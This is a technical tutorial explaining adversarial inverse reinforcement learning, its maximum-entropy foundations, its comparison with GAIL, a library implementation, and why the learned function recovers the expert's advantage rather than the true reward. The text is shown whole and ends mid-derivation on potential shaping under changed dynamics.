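# Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning: How a Reward Is Learned from Expert Traces and How It Relates to the True Reward

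## What does it mean to infer a reward from an expert's traces?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that infers a reward function from recordings of an expert's behaviour. The expert may be a person or another program. The reward function assigns a number to each situation to represent what the expert was trying to achieve. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the method. AIRL trains two models against each other: a policy that imitates the expert, and a classifier that distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's and contains the reward function.

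AIRL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, a field that dates from the late 1990s. It shares the field's central difficulty, which is that different aims can produce the same behaviour.

### Rewards and values on a library website

Suppose someone wants to renew a loan on a library's website. The page on the screen is the *state*, s, and a click on one of its links is an *action*, a. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of landing on each next page s' after a given click on a given page. These are all 0 or 1 unless the same click can lead to different pages, as when a link sometimes returns an error page. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each click on each page. The recorded sequence of pages and clicks from one visit is an *expert trace*, also called a trajectory or a demonstration.

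The *reward* is a number assigned to each step. Suppose this user dislikes waiting, so every page gives a reward of −1 except the renewal form, which gives 0 and ends the visit. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t clicks ahead by γ^t. The *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards over a visit. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return. The learner acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher returns.

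On this small site, the home page links to the account and help pages, the help page links only to the account page, and the account page links only to the form. The *value* V(s) of a page is the expected return from that page under a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and a user who always takes the shortest route, the account page has value −1, and the home and help pages each have value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The *Q-function*, Q(s,a), is the expected return from clicking a particular link and following the policy afterwards. On the home page, the account link has a Q of −1.9 and the help link has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71. Subtracting the page's value gives the *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains as the benefit of picking one action and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. The advantage is 0 for the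 account link and −0.81 for the help link.

### From behaviour back to reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, we are given an expert's traces instead of a reward, and the task is to find a reward that explains them. Control engineers had worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought it to machine learning, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) provided methods for solving it.

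If the goal is only a machine that does what the expert does, a copy of the expert's policy is enough, without inferring a reward. The simple way to get one is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to predict the recorded actions. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes a known weakness of cloning. A small mistake takes the copy into a state that the recordings do not cover, where another mistake is more likely, so the errors compound.

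A better reason to infer the reward is that it can still apply after the environment changes. Suppose the library redesigns its site and moves the account link into a menu. A copied habit of clicking in the top right corner would no longer work, but a learner could still use the reward "reach the form in few pages" to find the new route. Fu and colleagues give this kind of reuse as one reason to infer rewards, and wanting to know an agent's intentions for their own sake as another. Writing the reward by hand is often impractical. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the input is camera images, and that a reward for driving among other people is far harder to write.

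The difficulty is that the traces don't determine a unique reward. If every page of the library site has a reward of 0, every policy has a return of 0. Every policy is then optimal, including the user's, so the all-zero reward "explains" the traces perfectly. Any other constant reward c does the same, as long as the episode lasts equally long whatever the user clicks, because every policy then has a return of c/(1 − γ).

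That proviso matters because, if the visit ends at the form, a constant −1 per page encourages finishing quickly, while a constant +1 encourages delay. Gleave and Toyer relay a similar finding about Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose trial ends when it falls over. A fixed positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. A reward can therefore produce good behaviour while reflecting almost nothing the expert cared about.

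Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and made it the key issue of their paper. They used linear programming to choose the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies by the widest margin. They described this as a heuristic, and it does not guarantee finding the expert's actual reward.

Some of the surplus rewards are harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds bonuses that cancel along any route. Other differences change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited, where the traces provide no evidence. If no recorded user opened the page for paying fines, its reward could be almost anything low enough to keep users away.

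Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly sidestepped the issue by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of pages opened or forms completed. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so a policy whose expected totals match the expert's has the same expected return, whatever the weights are. This guarantees the policy's performance but doesn't determine the weights, and many different policies can match the same totals.

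### An expert who is sometimes wrong

The theory assumes optimal behaviour, but the people recorded also make mistakes. After one stray click on "help", the reward above no longer makes the trace optimal, and after enough stray clicks, only degenerate rewards do. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses both problems with one principle. It chooses the most spread-out (highest-entropy) distribution over routes that matches the expert's feature totals, because this adds no preference beyond those needed to match them. Routes with equal reward then get equal probability, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

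The 2008 version works cleanly only where the dynamics are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with random dynamics using a small example. A sure path leads to a state with reward 1; a shortcut leads there half the time and otherwise to a state with reward −100. The 2008 formula scores whole routes, including their chance outcomes, so it treats the shortcut's good outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of log 2, about 0.69. With some discount factors, it therefore predicts that a sensible agent takes the shortcut. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts, so future states cannot influence earlier choices. AIRL builds on this version, called maximum causal entropy, which is still in use. *Maximum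 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

The expert it describes is *soft-optimal*. Such an expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and three equations give its behaviour:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first is the ordinary definition of Q. The second replaces the maximum over actions with a "soft" maximum, to which every action contributes. The last makes the probability of an action the exponential of its advantage, so the advantage equals log π. The theory of AIRL relies heavily on this identity.

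On the library site, only the home page offers a choice, so its two Q-values are still −1.9 and −2.71. The soft value of the home page is log(e^−1.9 + e^−2.71) = −1.53, and the user clicks on the account link 69% of the time and on help 31% of the time. Better clicks are more likely, but every click is possible, so any trace has some probability under the model. The scale of the rewards now matters too. Doubling all the rewards raises the share of account clicks to 83%, because the gap between the Q-values doubles while the bonus for randomness stays the same.

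Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal version on five deliberately noisy recordings of a simulated helicopter hovering, each 100 time steps long. A maximum-margin method similar to Ng and Russell's remedy did badly because no cost function made such poor flights optimal. Under the original cost function, the controller that used the maximum-causal-entropy cost did at least as well as the recorded flights, and often better.

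### Fitting the reward to the traces

Learning now becomes a statistical problem: choose the reward under which the recorded traces are most probable. The probability of a trace is a product of the starting probability, the dynamics at each step and the policy at each step, and only the policy depends on the reward. So take logarithms and replace log π by Q − V, which is r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s) once the chance in the dynamics averages out. Added up along the trace with discounting, the values cancel in pairs, each page's value entering once with a plus and once with a minus. What is left, apart from terms that the reward does not affect, is

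(discounted reward along the trace) − V(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state. A good reward is high along the recorded routes, but it must not simply be high everywhere, because V(s₀) takes in every route the expert could have followed and rises too.

Let θ be the reward's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient of this quantity with respect to θ is the expert's average discounted sum of ∇r_θ, minus the average of the same sum under the policy that is soft-optimal for the current reward. Following the gradient raises the reward where the expert goes more often than that policy and lowers it where the expert goes less often, until the two averages are equal and learning stops.

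Suppose 10 of 100 recorded visits pass through the help page, but the model above predicts 31. The gradient lowers the help page's reward from −1, and at about −2.54 the model predicts 10. The model also predicts 10 if the help page's reward stays at −1 and the account page's rises to about +14.4, because visiting the help page then delays a large reward by one click. The likelihood is therefore the same for a user who dislikes the help page and one who is very keen on the account page. If the account page had a refresh button, the first user would soon move on to the form, while the second would stay and keep pressing refresh. Fu and colleagues explain that maximum entropy determines which policy lies behind the traces but not which reward lies behind the policy.

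This doesn't necessarily matter for predicting behaviour in a fixed environment. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted road preferences to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

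Computing V(s₀) takes a lot of computation. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a route is exp(return)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible routes, and V(s₀) is log Z. The library site has two routes and Z is 0.216, but a site with ten links on every page has 10^20 routes of twenty clicks. The taxi study avoided listing routes by working backwards from the destination one step at a time, which requires a known map and a number for every state on it. This isn't possible for a robot arm, because its joint angles vary continuously and nobody knows its exact dynamics. Z also has to be recalculated every time the reward is adjusted.

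### The two ideas that AIRL joined

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates Z from samples. Routes are drawn from a convenient distribution q, each is weighted by exp(return)/q(route), and the average weight is an estimate of Z. In principle any q that covers all the routes works, but one that rarely produces the high-return routes gives very unstable estimates. The ideal q is the soft-optimal policy, which took too much computation to find, so the method improves q during training. A policy trains on the current reward for a few steps, its routes are used to estimate Z, the reward is updated, and the policy trains again. The policy never has to be optimal, because the weights correct for the difference. This let Finn and colleagues use a neural network as the reward (they write of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed) and teach a real robot to put a dish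 in a rack from human demonstrations. With small batches, they had to mix the expert's own traces into the samples, because otherwise the objective often diverged to infinity.

The other ingredient came from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator that turns random noise into images alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator outputs

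D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_data and p_gen are the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. If training reaches its ideal end, the two distributions coincide and D is one half everywhere.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues noticed that GAN training and guided cost learning are the same procedure when the generator is a policy. With an image generator, nobody can compute p_gen(x), so the discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. With a policy, the probability of each action is known, so p_gen can be written into the formula directly, and only p_data has to be learned. If exp(return)/Z replaces p_data, training the discriminator adjusts the reward just as guided cost learning does, and training the generator to fool the discriminator improves the sampler. Their argument was purely theoretical and dealt with entire traces. When Fu and colleagues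 implemented it, it learned very poorly because the discriminator's outputs for whole traces vary too much from sample to sample, so AIRL's discriminator classifies single steps instead.

### What "true reward" means in a benchmark

To check a learned reward, one needs something to compare it with. In the experiments on AIRL, the *true reward* is a function that researchers have written in code. Fu and colleagues train an expert on that function, record the expert's traces and give the learner only those traces. Their smallest test has 16 states and 4 actions, and the true reward is 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 everywhere else. They solve these small problems with the soft-value equations above, so the expert's behaviour is soft-optimal by construction, which cannot be guaranteed for a person. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had no written reward function for the taxi drivers, so they could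 score their model on the routes it predicted but not on the reward it learned.

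## How does AIRL train a policy and a reward against each other?

AIRL begins with a set of expert traces, an untrained policy π and an untrained function f. The function assigns a number to each step from a state s, through an action a, to the next state s'. Fu and colleagues then repeat a round of four operations:

1. Run π in the environment and record its traces.
2. Train a classifier D to separate the steps in the expert's traces from the steps in the policy's traces.
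3. Compute the training signal r̂ = log D − log(1 − D) for each of the policy's steps.
4. Update π by reinforcement learning, with r̂ as the reward.

A round of training doesn't use the true reward, but it does need an environment where the policy can act to produce its traces. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that AIRL therefore can't be used when all we have is a fixed log of past decisions, such as a record of physicians' treatment choices.

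### The classifier and the training signal

The classifier has a fixed form:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

This is the GAN discriminator formula, with exp f replacing the expert's probability and the current policy's π(a|s) replacing the generator's. The discriminator's only trainable parameters are those of f. The full version of AIRL splits f into a reward term g and a shaping term h, but the derivations below hold for any f.

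The formula for D includes π to account for actions that may appear often in the policy's traces simply because the current policy favours them, as Kang explains. The classifier therefore compares exp f with the policy's probability of taking the action, so the same f gives a different D once the policy changes. Any policy can be used as long as its probabilities are available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) keeps the formula but replaces π with a mixture of policies that plan to different depths.

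Training the classifier is ordinary logistic regression. It adjusts f to raise the average of log D over the expert's steps plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's steps.

The training signal then simplifies. Since 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp f + π(a|s)), D and 1 − D have the same denominator, which drops out when we subtract the logarithms:

r̂ = log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s)

In any state, the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the entropy of the policy there, written H(π(·|s)). The expected total of the signal is therefore

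E_π[Σ r̂] = E_π[Σ (f + H(π(·|s)))].

This is the soft-optimal expert's objective, with f as the reward. Operation 4 is therefore entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on f, and the policy that maximises the total is the soft-optimal policy for f. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) writes the objective as a loss to minimise, −f + log π. The loss is lower for actions with a high learned reward. It is higher for actions the policy already takes often, which keeps the policy exploring. Gleave and Toyer add that r̂ is the sum of log D and −log(1 − D), two signals commonly used to train GAN generators, and that both have the same fixed point.

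There is one oddity, which is that r̂ contains the policy that it trains. Suppose the learner computed r̂ once and then treated the results as fixed rewards. A long enough run of reinforcement learning would put all the probability on whichever action had the highest r̂, and the entropy bonus would have no effect. A small update avoids this. In a single state, the gradient of E_π[f − log π] is

E_π[∇log π × (f − log π)] − E_π[∇log π],

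and the second average is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1. What remains is the usual policy gradient with r̂ as the reward. So a short step on fixed values of r̂ goes in the right direction, provided that AIRL recomputes them before going much further. Fu and colleagues' algorithm allows any policy optimiser. For their simulated robots they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

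### One round with numbers

Suppose a state has two actions. The expert picks action 1 with probability 0.711, and the untrained policy picks each action half the time. If the expert and the policy each reach the state 1,000 times, the classifier's data contains 711 expert steps and 500 policy steps with action 1. The best estimate of the probability that a step with action 1 came from the expert is then 711/1,211, or 0.587. For action 2, it is 289/789, or 0.366.

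| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| Policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best D | 0.587 | 0.366 |
| f | −0.341 | −1.241 |
| r̂ = f − log π | 0.352 | −0.548 |

Logistic regression reaches these values by repeatedly adjusting f. If f starts at 0 for both actions, D starts at 0.667 for both. The slope of the classifier's objective with respect to f for action 1 is 711 × (1 − D) − 500 × D. At the start this is −96, so training lowers f. When f reaches −0.341, both products equal 294 and training stops changing f. This value is log 0.711, the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action 1.

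The policy now receives a reward r̂ of 0.352 for action 1 and −0.548 for action 2, so reinforcement learning shifts it towards action 1. If the update raises the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, the best f in the next round is the same, but r̂ moves closer to zero, to 0.170 for action 1 and −0.325 for action 2, because log π has changed. If a later update overshoots to 0.8, r̂ becomes −0.118 for action 1 and 0.368 for action 2, which pushes the policy back. When the probability is 0.711, r̂ is zero and D is one half for both actions, and f still equals the logarithms of the expert's probabilities.

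The example assumes that expert and policy visit the state equally often. Early in training they usually don't, and then the best f has an extra term:

f = log π_E(a|s) + log(expert's visits to s / policy's visits to s)

If the expert visits the state three times as often as the policy, the extra term is log 3, or 1.099. It raises f to 0.758 and −0.143, and r̂ to 1.451 and 0.550. Both values of r̂ are now positive, so the policy gains from reaching the state even if it then takes the expert's less favoured action. This helps imitation because it draws the policy to states where the expert spends time. But f now depends on the current policy as well as the expert, so it goes out of date as the policy learns to visit the state more often. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) splits the log ratio between learner and expert into the same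 two parts, one for actions and one for states.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) notes that, with the best classifier, r̂ is the log of the ratio between how often the expert visits a state-action pair and how often the policy does. Maximising the policy's average r̂ therefore minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is large when the policy visits pairs that the expert rarely visits. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) classifies AIRL the same way.

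*f-IRL* (2020) objects that training the classifier to its optimum in each round makes f depend on the current policy, so f isn't a fixed reward function. The objection seems right, but it doesn't invalidate the divergence calculation, which is enough for someone who only wants a policy. It matters for recovering the reward, because if training stops early, f still contains the visit ratios of a half-trained policy.

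### Does the classifier's gradient match the maximum-entropy gradient?

One way to learn a reward from expert traces is to find the reward r that makes those traces most probable. The gradient for this objective is ∇r summed along each trace and averaged over the expert's traces, minus the same average under the policy that is soft-optimal for r. AIRL trains a classifier instead, so it is a form of inverse reinforcement learning only to the extent that the classifier's gradient matches this one.

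To compare them, differentiate the classifier's objective. The gradient of log D is (1 − D)∇f, and the gradient of log(1 − D) is −D∇f. Summing over the steps of a trace gives

E_expert[Σ (1 − D)∇f] − E_π[Σ D∇f].

Training therefore raises f on expert steps that the classifier doubts and lowers it on policy steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Now suppose D happens to be one half on every step. The expression becomes

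½ (E_expert[Σ ∇f] − E_π[Σ ∇f]),

which is half the maximum-entropy gradient with f as the reward. The factor of one half changes only the size of the step.

D is one half whenever exp f equals π(a|s). Gleave and Toyer prove a theorem for a case where this holds, in which f is the soft-optimal advantage for some reward r_θ and π is the soft-optimal policy for the same reward. The log of a soft-optimal policy equals the advantage, so f = log π and D is one half. The policy may not resemble the expert yet, so the gradient may be nonzero.

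The match for f also holds for r_θ. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the advantage is r_θ(s,a) + V(s') − V(s). When we sum it along a trace, the values cancel except at the starting state. Because the expert and the policy start from the same states, that remaining term cancels when we subtract one average from the other.

Gleave and Toyer qualify their theorem by noting that nothing forces f to be an advantage during training. A soft-optimal advantage is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be positive when there are finitely many actions. But in the example, f was 0.758 for action 1 when the expert visited the state three times as often as the policy, so exp f was 2.13, which is too large to be a probability. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AIRL converges, and they offer it only as intuition for why the method often works well.

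Discounting also breaks the match, because the classifier weights every step of a trace equally, while the maximum-entropy gradient weights step t by γ^t. Researchers still routinely use AIRL with discounting.

Fu and colleagues had argued for the match differently, by importance sampling, the technique that guided cost learning uses to estimate Z. The classifier's gradient can be rewritten as

E_expert[Σ ∇f] − E_mix[Σ 2D∇f],

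where the mixture is half expert steps and half policy steps. If 2D were the correct importance weight, the second average would equal the average under the soft-optimal policy, and the gradient would be exactly the maximum-entropy one.

*f-IRL* shows that the weights are correct only at the end of training, when the policy matches the expert and the classifier is optimal. It concludes that AIRL is not equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and may be optimising a biased objective. Kang derives the same gradient, but explicitly assumes that the samples come from the mixture the weights require and that exp f times the policy's state visits equals the visits under the maximum-entropy model.

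The claim in *f-IRL* sounds stricter than Gleave and Toyer's result, but the two are compatible. In Gleave and Toyer's case, every weight 2D is 1, so the second average is the average over the mixture. Half of that mixture is the expert's data, which cancels half of the first term. The gradient therefore points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be. *f-IRL* is correct that exact equality fails before the end of training, but the direction can still be right earlier, under a condition that AIRL does not enforce.

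### Why single steps worked better than full traces

The full-trace method of Finn, Christiano and colleagues uses the same classifier formula, with f(τ) and π(τ) for a whole trace τ in place of the single-step quantities. Fu and colleagues call it GAN-GCL, for "generative adversarial network guided cost learning". (Their background section prints its training signal with the sign reversed, which would reward the policy for being caught.)

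The probability of a trace includes the environment's dynamics, which cancel because they appear in both the expert's model and the policy's. Kang shows that the log-odds of a trace, log D − log(1 − D), are then the sum of f − log π over its steps, plus a constant.

Summing r̂ over a whole trace causes the trouble. Suppose a trace consists of 200 choices like the one in the table. r̂ averages 0.092 when the expert chooses and −0.098 when the policy does. Over 200 choices, these small values add up to average log-odds of about 18 for an expert trace and −20 for a policy trace. A classifier with those log-odds is wrong about once in a hundred million typical traces. Its gradient contains the factors 1 − D on expert traces and D on policy traces. Both are then practically zero, so f stops learning while the policy is still choosing at random.

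The totals are also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 among the policy's traces. A trace one standard deviation above the average has odds nearly 600 times those of the average trace, so a few traces with high totals by chance dominate any estimate that weights traces by their odds.

A full-trace classifier also has much less data to learn from. Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 expert demonstrations on their benchmark tasks, so a full-trace classifier has 50 positive examples. If each demonstration had 200 steps, a single-step classifier would have 10,000. They report that the full-trace classifier easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal, and that GAN-GCL failed on all but the simplest of their four tasks. A single score for a whole trace also doesn't show which of its steps were good.

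AIRL keeps one term of the sum, f − log π, and uses it as the log-odds of a single step. Kang warns that the full-trace classifier does not reduce to this for single steps, because a true single-step classifier would have to account for every time and history at which the same step could occur. Kang's justification is that the shortcut gives the policy the entropy-regularised objective and gives f approximately the maximum-entropy gradient. The shortcut also introduces the visit ratio into f. The best single-step classifier depends on how often the expert and the policy reach each state, and the formula for D has no separate term for this, so f absorbs it.

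### How GAIL differs

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, uses almost the same training loop. It also classifies single steps and trains a policy to produce steps that the classifier labels as the expert's. But its classifier is an unrestricted neural network, with no built-in π(a|s) term and no separate component that represents the reward.

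For a fixed policy, the best GAIL classifier has the same outputs as AIRL's, 0.587 and 0.366 in the example. In the open-source Python library imitation, GAIL converts each output D into a reward of −log(1 − D), which gives 0.885 for action 1 and 0.456 for action 2. This difference in reward moves the policy toward the expert. Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half and the reward is log 2, or 0.693, for every action in every state the expert visits. A new policy trained on that reward would learn nothing about what the expert preferred.

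AIRL's classifier also ends at one half everywhere, so its output D is as uninformative as GAIL's. But AIRL computes D from two components, f and π. When D is one half, f equals log π, and by then π equals the expert's policy. The values of f are therefore the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, −0.341 and −1.241, and AIRL can keep f after discarding the classifier.

One could save GAIL's reward from earlier in training, before it goes flat, but Kang notes that GAIL's log-odds give the ratio of the expert's visits to the current policy's visits. An early snapshot would therefore describe how the expert differed from one half-trained policy, and it might be useless or misleading for any other. Losing the reward doesn't matter for GAIL's aim, which is to match the expert's behaviour. On tasks where nothing changes after training, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between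 GAIL and AIRL.

### A present-day implementation

The imitation library also contains AIRL, and its *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* documentation page includes a complete example for CartPole, a task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The user supplies at least 60 expert episodes, an environment, a network for f and a reinforcement learning algorithm. The example uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like Fu and colleagues' optimiser, limits how far each update moves the policy. Each round updates the classifier 16 times. The demonstration runs for 20,000 environment steps, but the number recommended in a code comment for matching the expert is 2 million.

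The expert data can be complete traces or separate steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. The imitation library doesn't need the expert's rewards or the probabilities with which the expert chose its actions. It does need the learner's probabilities for both the expert's actions and the learner's own, because log π(a|s) enters the classifier for every step in a batch, and each batch contains equal numbers of expert and learner steps. Training therefore can't start unless the learner has a stochastic policy of a supported type. Supported types include PPO's actor-critic policies and those of soft actor-critic (SAC), which has a built-in entropy bonus.

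The documentation also states that the expert must be stochastic. At the end of training f equals log π_E(a|s). If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, every other action has probability zero, and f would have to be minus infinity there, which no network can output. Training would keep pushing f down on the actions the expert never took, so the result would depend on when training stopped. The learned f would also rank all of these actions equally, although some may be nearly as good as the chosen one and others disastrous. With continuous actions, f would have to be infinite at the chosen action, because a deterministic expert's probability density is infinite there.

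The library trains the policy on f alone, omitting the −log π term from the derivation. The classifier still uses log π, but any entropy bonus in the policy's objective has to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC includes one. PPO has an optional bonus, and the CartPole example sets its weight to 0. In the two-action state, a policy trained on f = −0.341 and −1.241 without a bonus would eventually take action 1 every time, while the expert takes it 71.1% of the time. This may not hurt the score on CartPole, since a policy can balance the pole without copying the expert's randomness. But the argument that f ends as log π_E assumes that the policy matches the expert's probabilities, and there's no reason to expect that with a weight of 0. Fu and colleagues used the theoretical entropy weight of 1.0 for a maze task, but 0.1 for three simulated robots.

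By default, the library stops with an error if the traces differ in length. As with Hopper, when an episode ends can reveal information about the reward. Gleave and Toyer identify a related gap in AIRL. It trains the classifier only on the steps before an episode ends, so f never learns a value for having finished, and many implementations implicitly treat that value as zero. Fixed-length episodes avoid the problem.

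After training, the library provides the complete learned function f, which was used to train the generator policy, and a version without the shaping term for training new policies.

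## Why does the simplest version learn the expert's advantage and not the true reward?

In the simplest version of AIRL, f is one unrestricted function of the state and the action, f(s,a), with no split into a reward term and a shaping term. If training reaches its ideal end, D is one half everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For a soft-optimal expert, this is the advantage:

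f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q and V are the expert's soft values under the true reward.

The library site shows how different this can be from the true reward. Given enough traces of the soft-optimal user, who clicks on the home page's account link 69% of the time, AIRL would end with these values:

| Click | True reward | f |
|---|---|---|
| Home page to account page | −1 | −0.368 |
| Home page to help page | −1 | −1.178 |
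| Help page to account page | −1 | 0 |
| Account page to form | −1 | 0 |

The help and account pages have only one link each. The user always clicks it, so f is log 1 = 0, even though the user dislikes these pages. On the home page, the two clicks have the same reward, but f is lower for the help link because it leads to a longer route. As Kang explains, we can tell from the expert's behaviour that one action is more attractive than another, but not how much of the attraction comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

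### In what sense is the advantage a valid reward?

A learner that maximises f plus the entropy bonus on the same site ends up with the expert's policy. We can check this by guessing that the soft value of every state under f is zero. The Q-value of an action is then f(s,a), which equals log π_E(a|s). Summing exp Q over the actions gives the total of the expert's probabilities, which is 1, so the soft value is log 1 = 0, as guessed. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp f, which is π_E. Gleave and Toyer note, equivalently, that the advantage of f is f itself.

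Every state is worth zero to this learner, so it can choose actions by the immediate value of f alone, without planning. The values of f already reflect the expert's planning, which makes f convenient for relearning the same task in the same environment.

It also means that f contains very little information beyond the expert's policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call log π(a|s) a "trivial estimator" of the reward, because it fits any observed behaviour perfectly. It can be computed without adversarial training, by estimating how often the expert takes each action in each state and taking the logarithm. The simplest version of AIRL is therefore no better than behavioural cloning for finding out what the expert wanted.

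### The shaping theorem

The advantage is one member of a large family of rewards that all lead to the same behaviour. The theorem that describes this family came from research on how to give a learner extra rewards as hints without changing what it should do.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that receives a reward of −1 per step and 100 at a goal, with no discounting. To encourage progress, we might add 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1, and never arriving can earn more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a similar result when they rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting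 point.

The solution is to subtract 3 for each step back as well. A step forward and a step back then cost 2 in total, as they did before the hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Their theorem has two halves:

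- Whatever the potential, a policy is optimal under the new reward exactly when it is optimal under the old one.
- If an added reward does not have this form, there are some dynamics and some original reward for which it makes the learner choose a policy that was not optimal before.

The first half follows from a sum. Along a trace that starts in s₀, the discounted total of the added rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

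Neighbouring terms cancel, just as the values did in the log-probability of a trace, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change where the trace started, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking alone. (If the episode can end, the last potential has nothing to cancel it, so the end state needs a potential of zero when there is discounting.)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that going round in a loop can earn a shaping reward. If γ is 0.9 and a state has a potential of −10, staying there gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 if the agent stays forever. Leaving for a state with potential 0 and staying there gives the same total, but all of it arrives on the first step.

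The second half of the theorem describes what can go wrong when we don't know the dynamics. If we do know them, other additions may be safe too. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that, with known dynamics, an added reward is safe for any original reward if and only if every policy would be optimal under the added reward alone. Potential shaping meets this condition because every policy collects the same total from it, −Φ(s₀).

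All of this also holds for soft-optimal experts. Gleave and Toyer show that shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage, and therefore the policy, stays the same.

The advantage itself is the true reward shaped with the expert's value function as the potential. If each action has a certain outcome s', then

f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s).

For the help link, this gives −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) + 1.532 = −1.178, as in the table. Klassen notes that using the value function as the potential makes every state's value zero, which would make learning easy. This is why a learner trained on f doesn't have to plan.

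More traces would not remove the shaping. Kang states the result, due to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021), that two rewards on states and actions give the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 rewards to find, but the expert's policy provides only 48 independent numbers, three per state, because the four probabilities in each state sum to 1. The missing 16 numbers are the potentials of the 16 states.

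### Why shaping stops being harmless when the dynamics change

The sum cancels because each step adds a potential for arriving in a state, and the next step subtracts the same potential for leaving it. This is true wherever the action leads, if the reward function takes the actual next state as an input. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is harmless under all dynamics.

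But f(s,a) has no input for the next state. It stores a single number for each action, calculated from the place where that action led during training. If T(s,a) is the old destination and T'(s,a) the new one, f still adds the potential of T(s,a), while the next step subtracts the potential of T'(s,a). The amount left over is

γ(Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a))).

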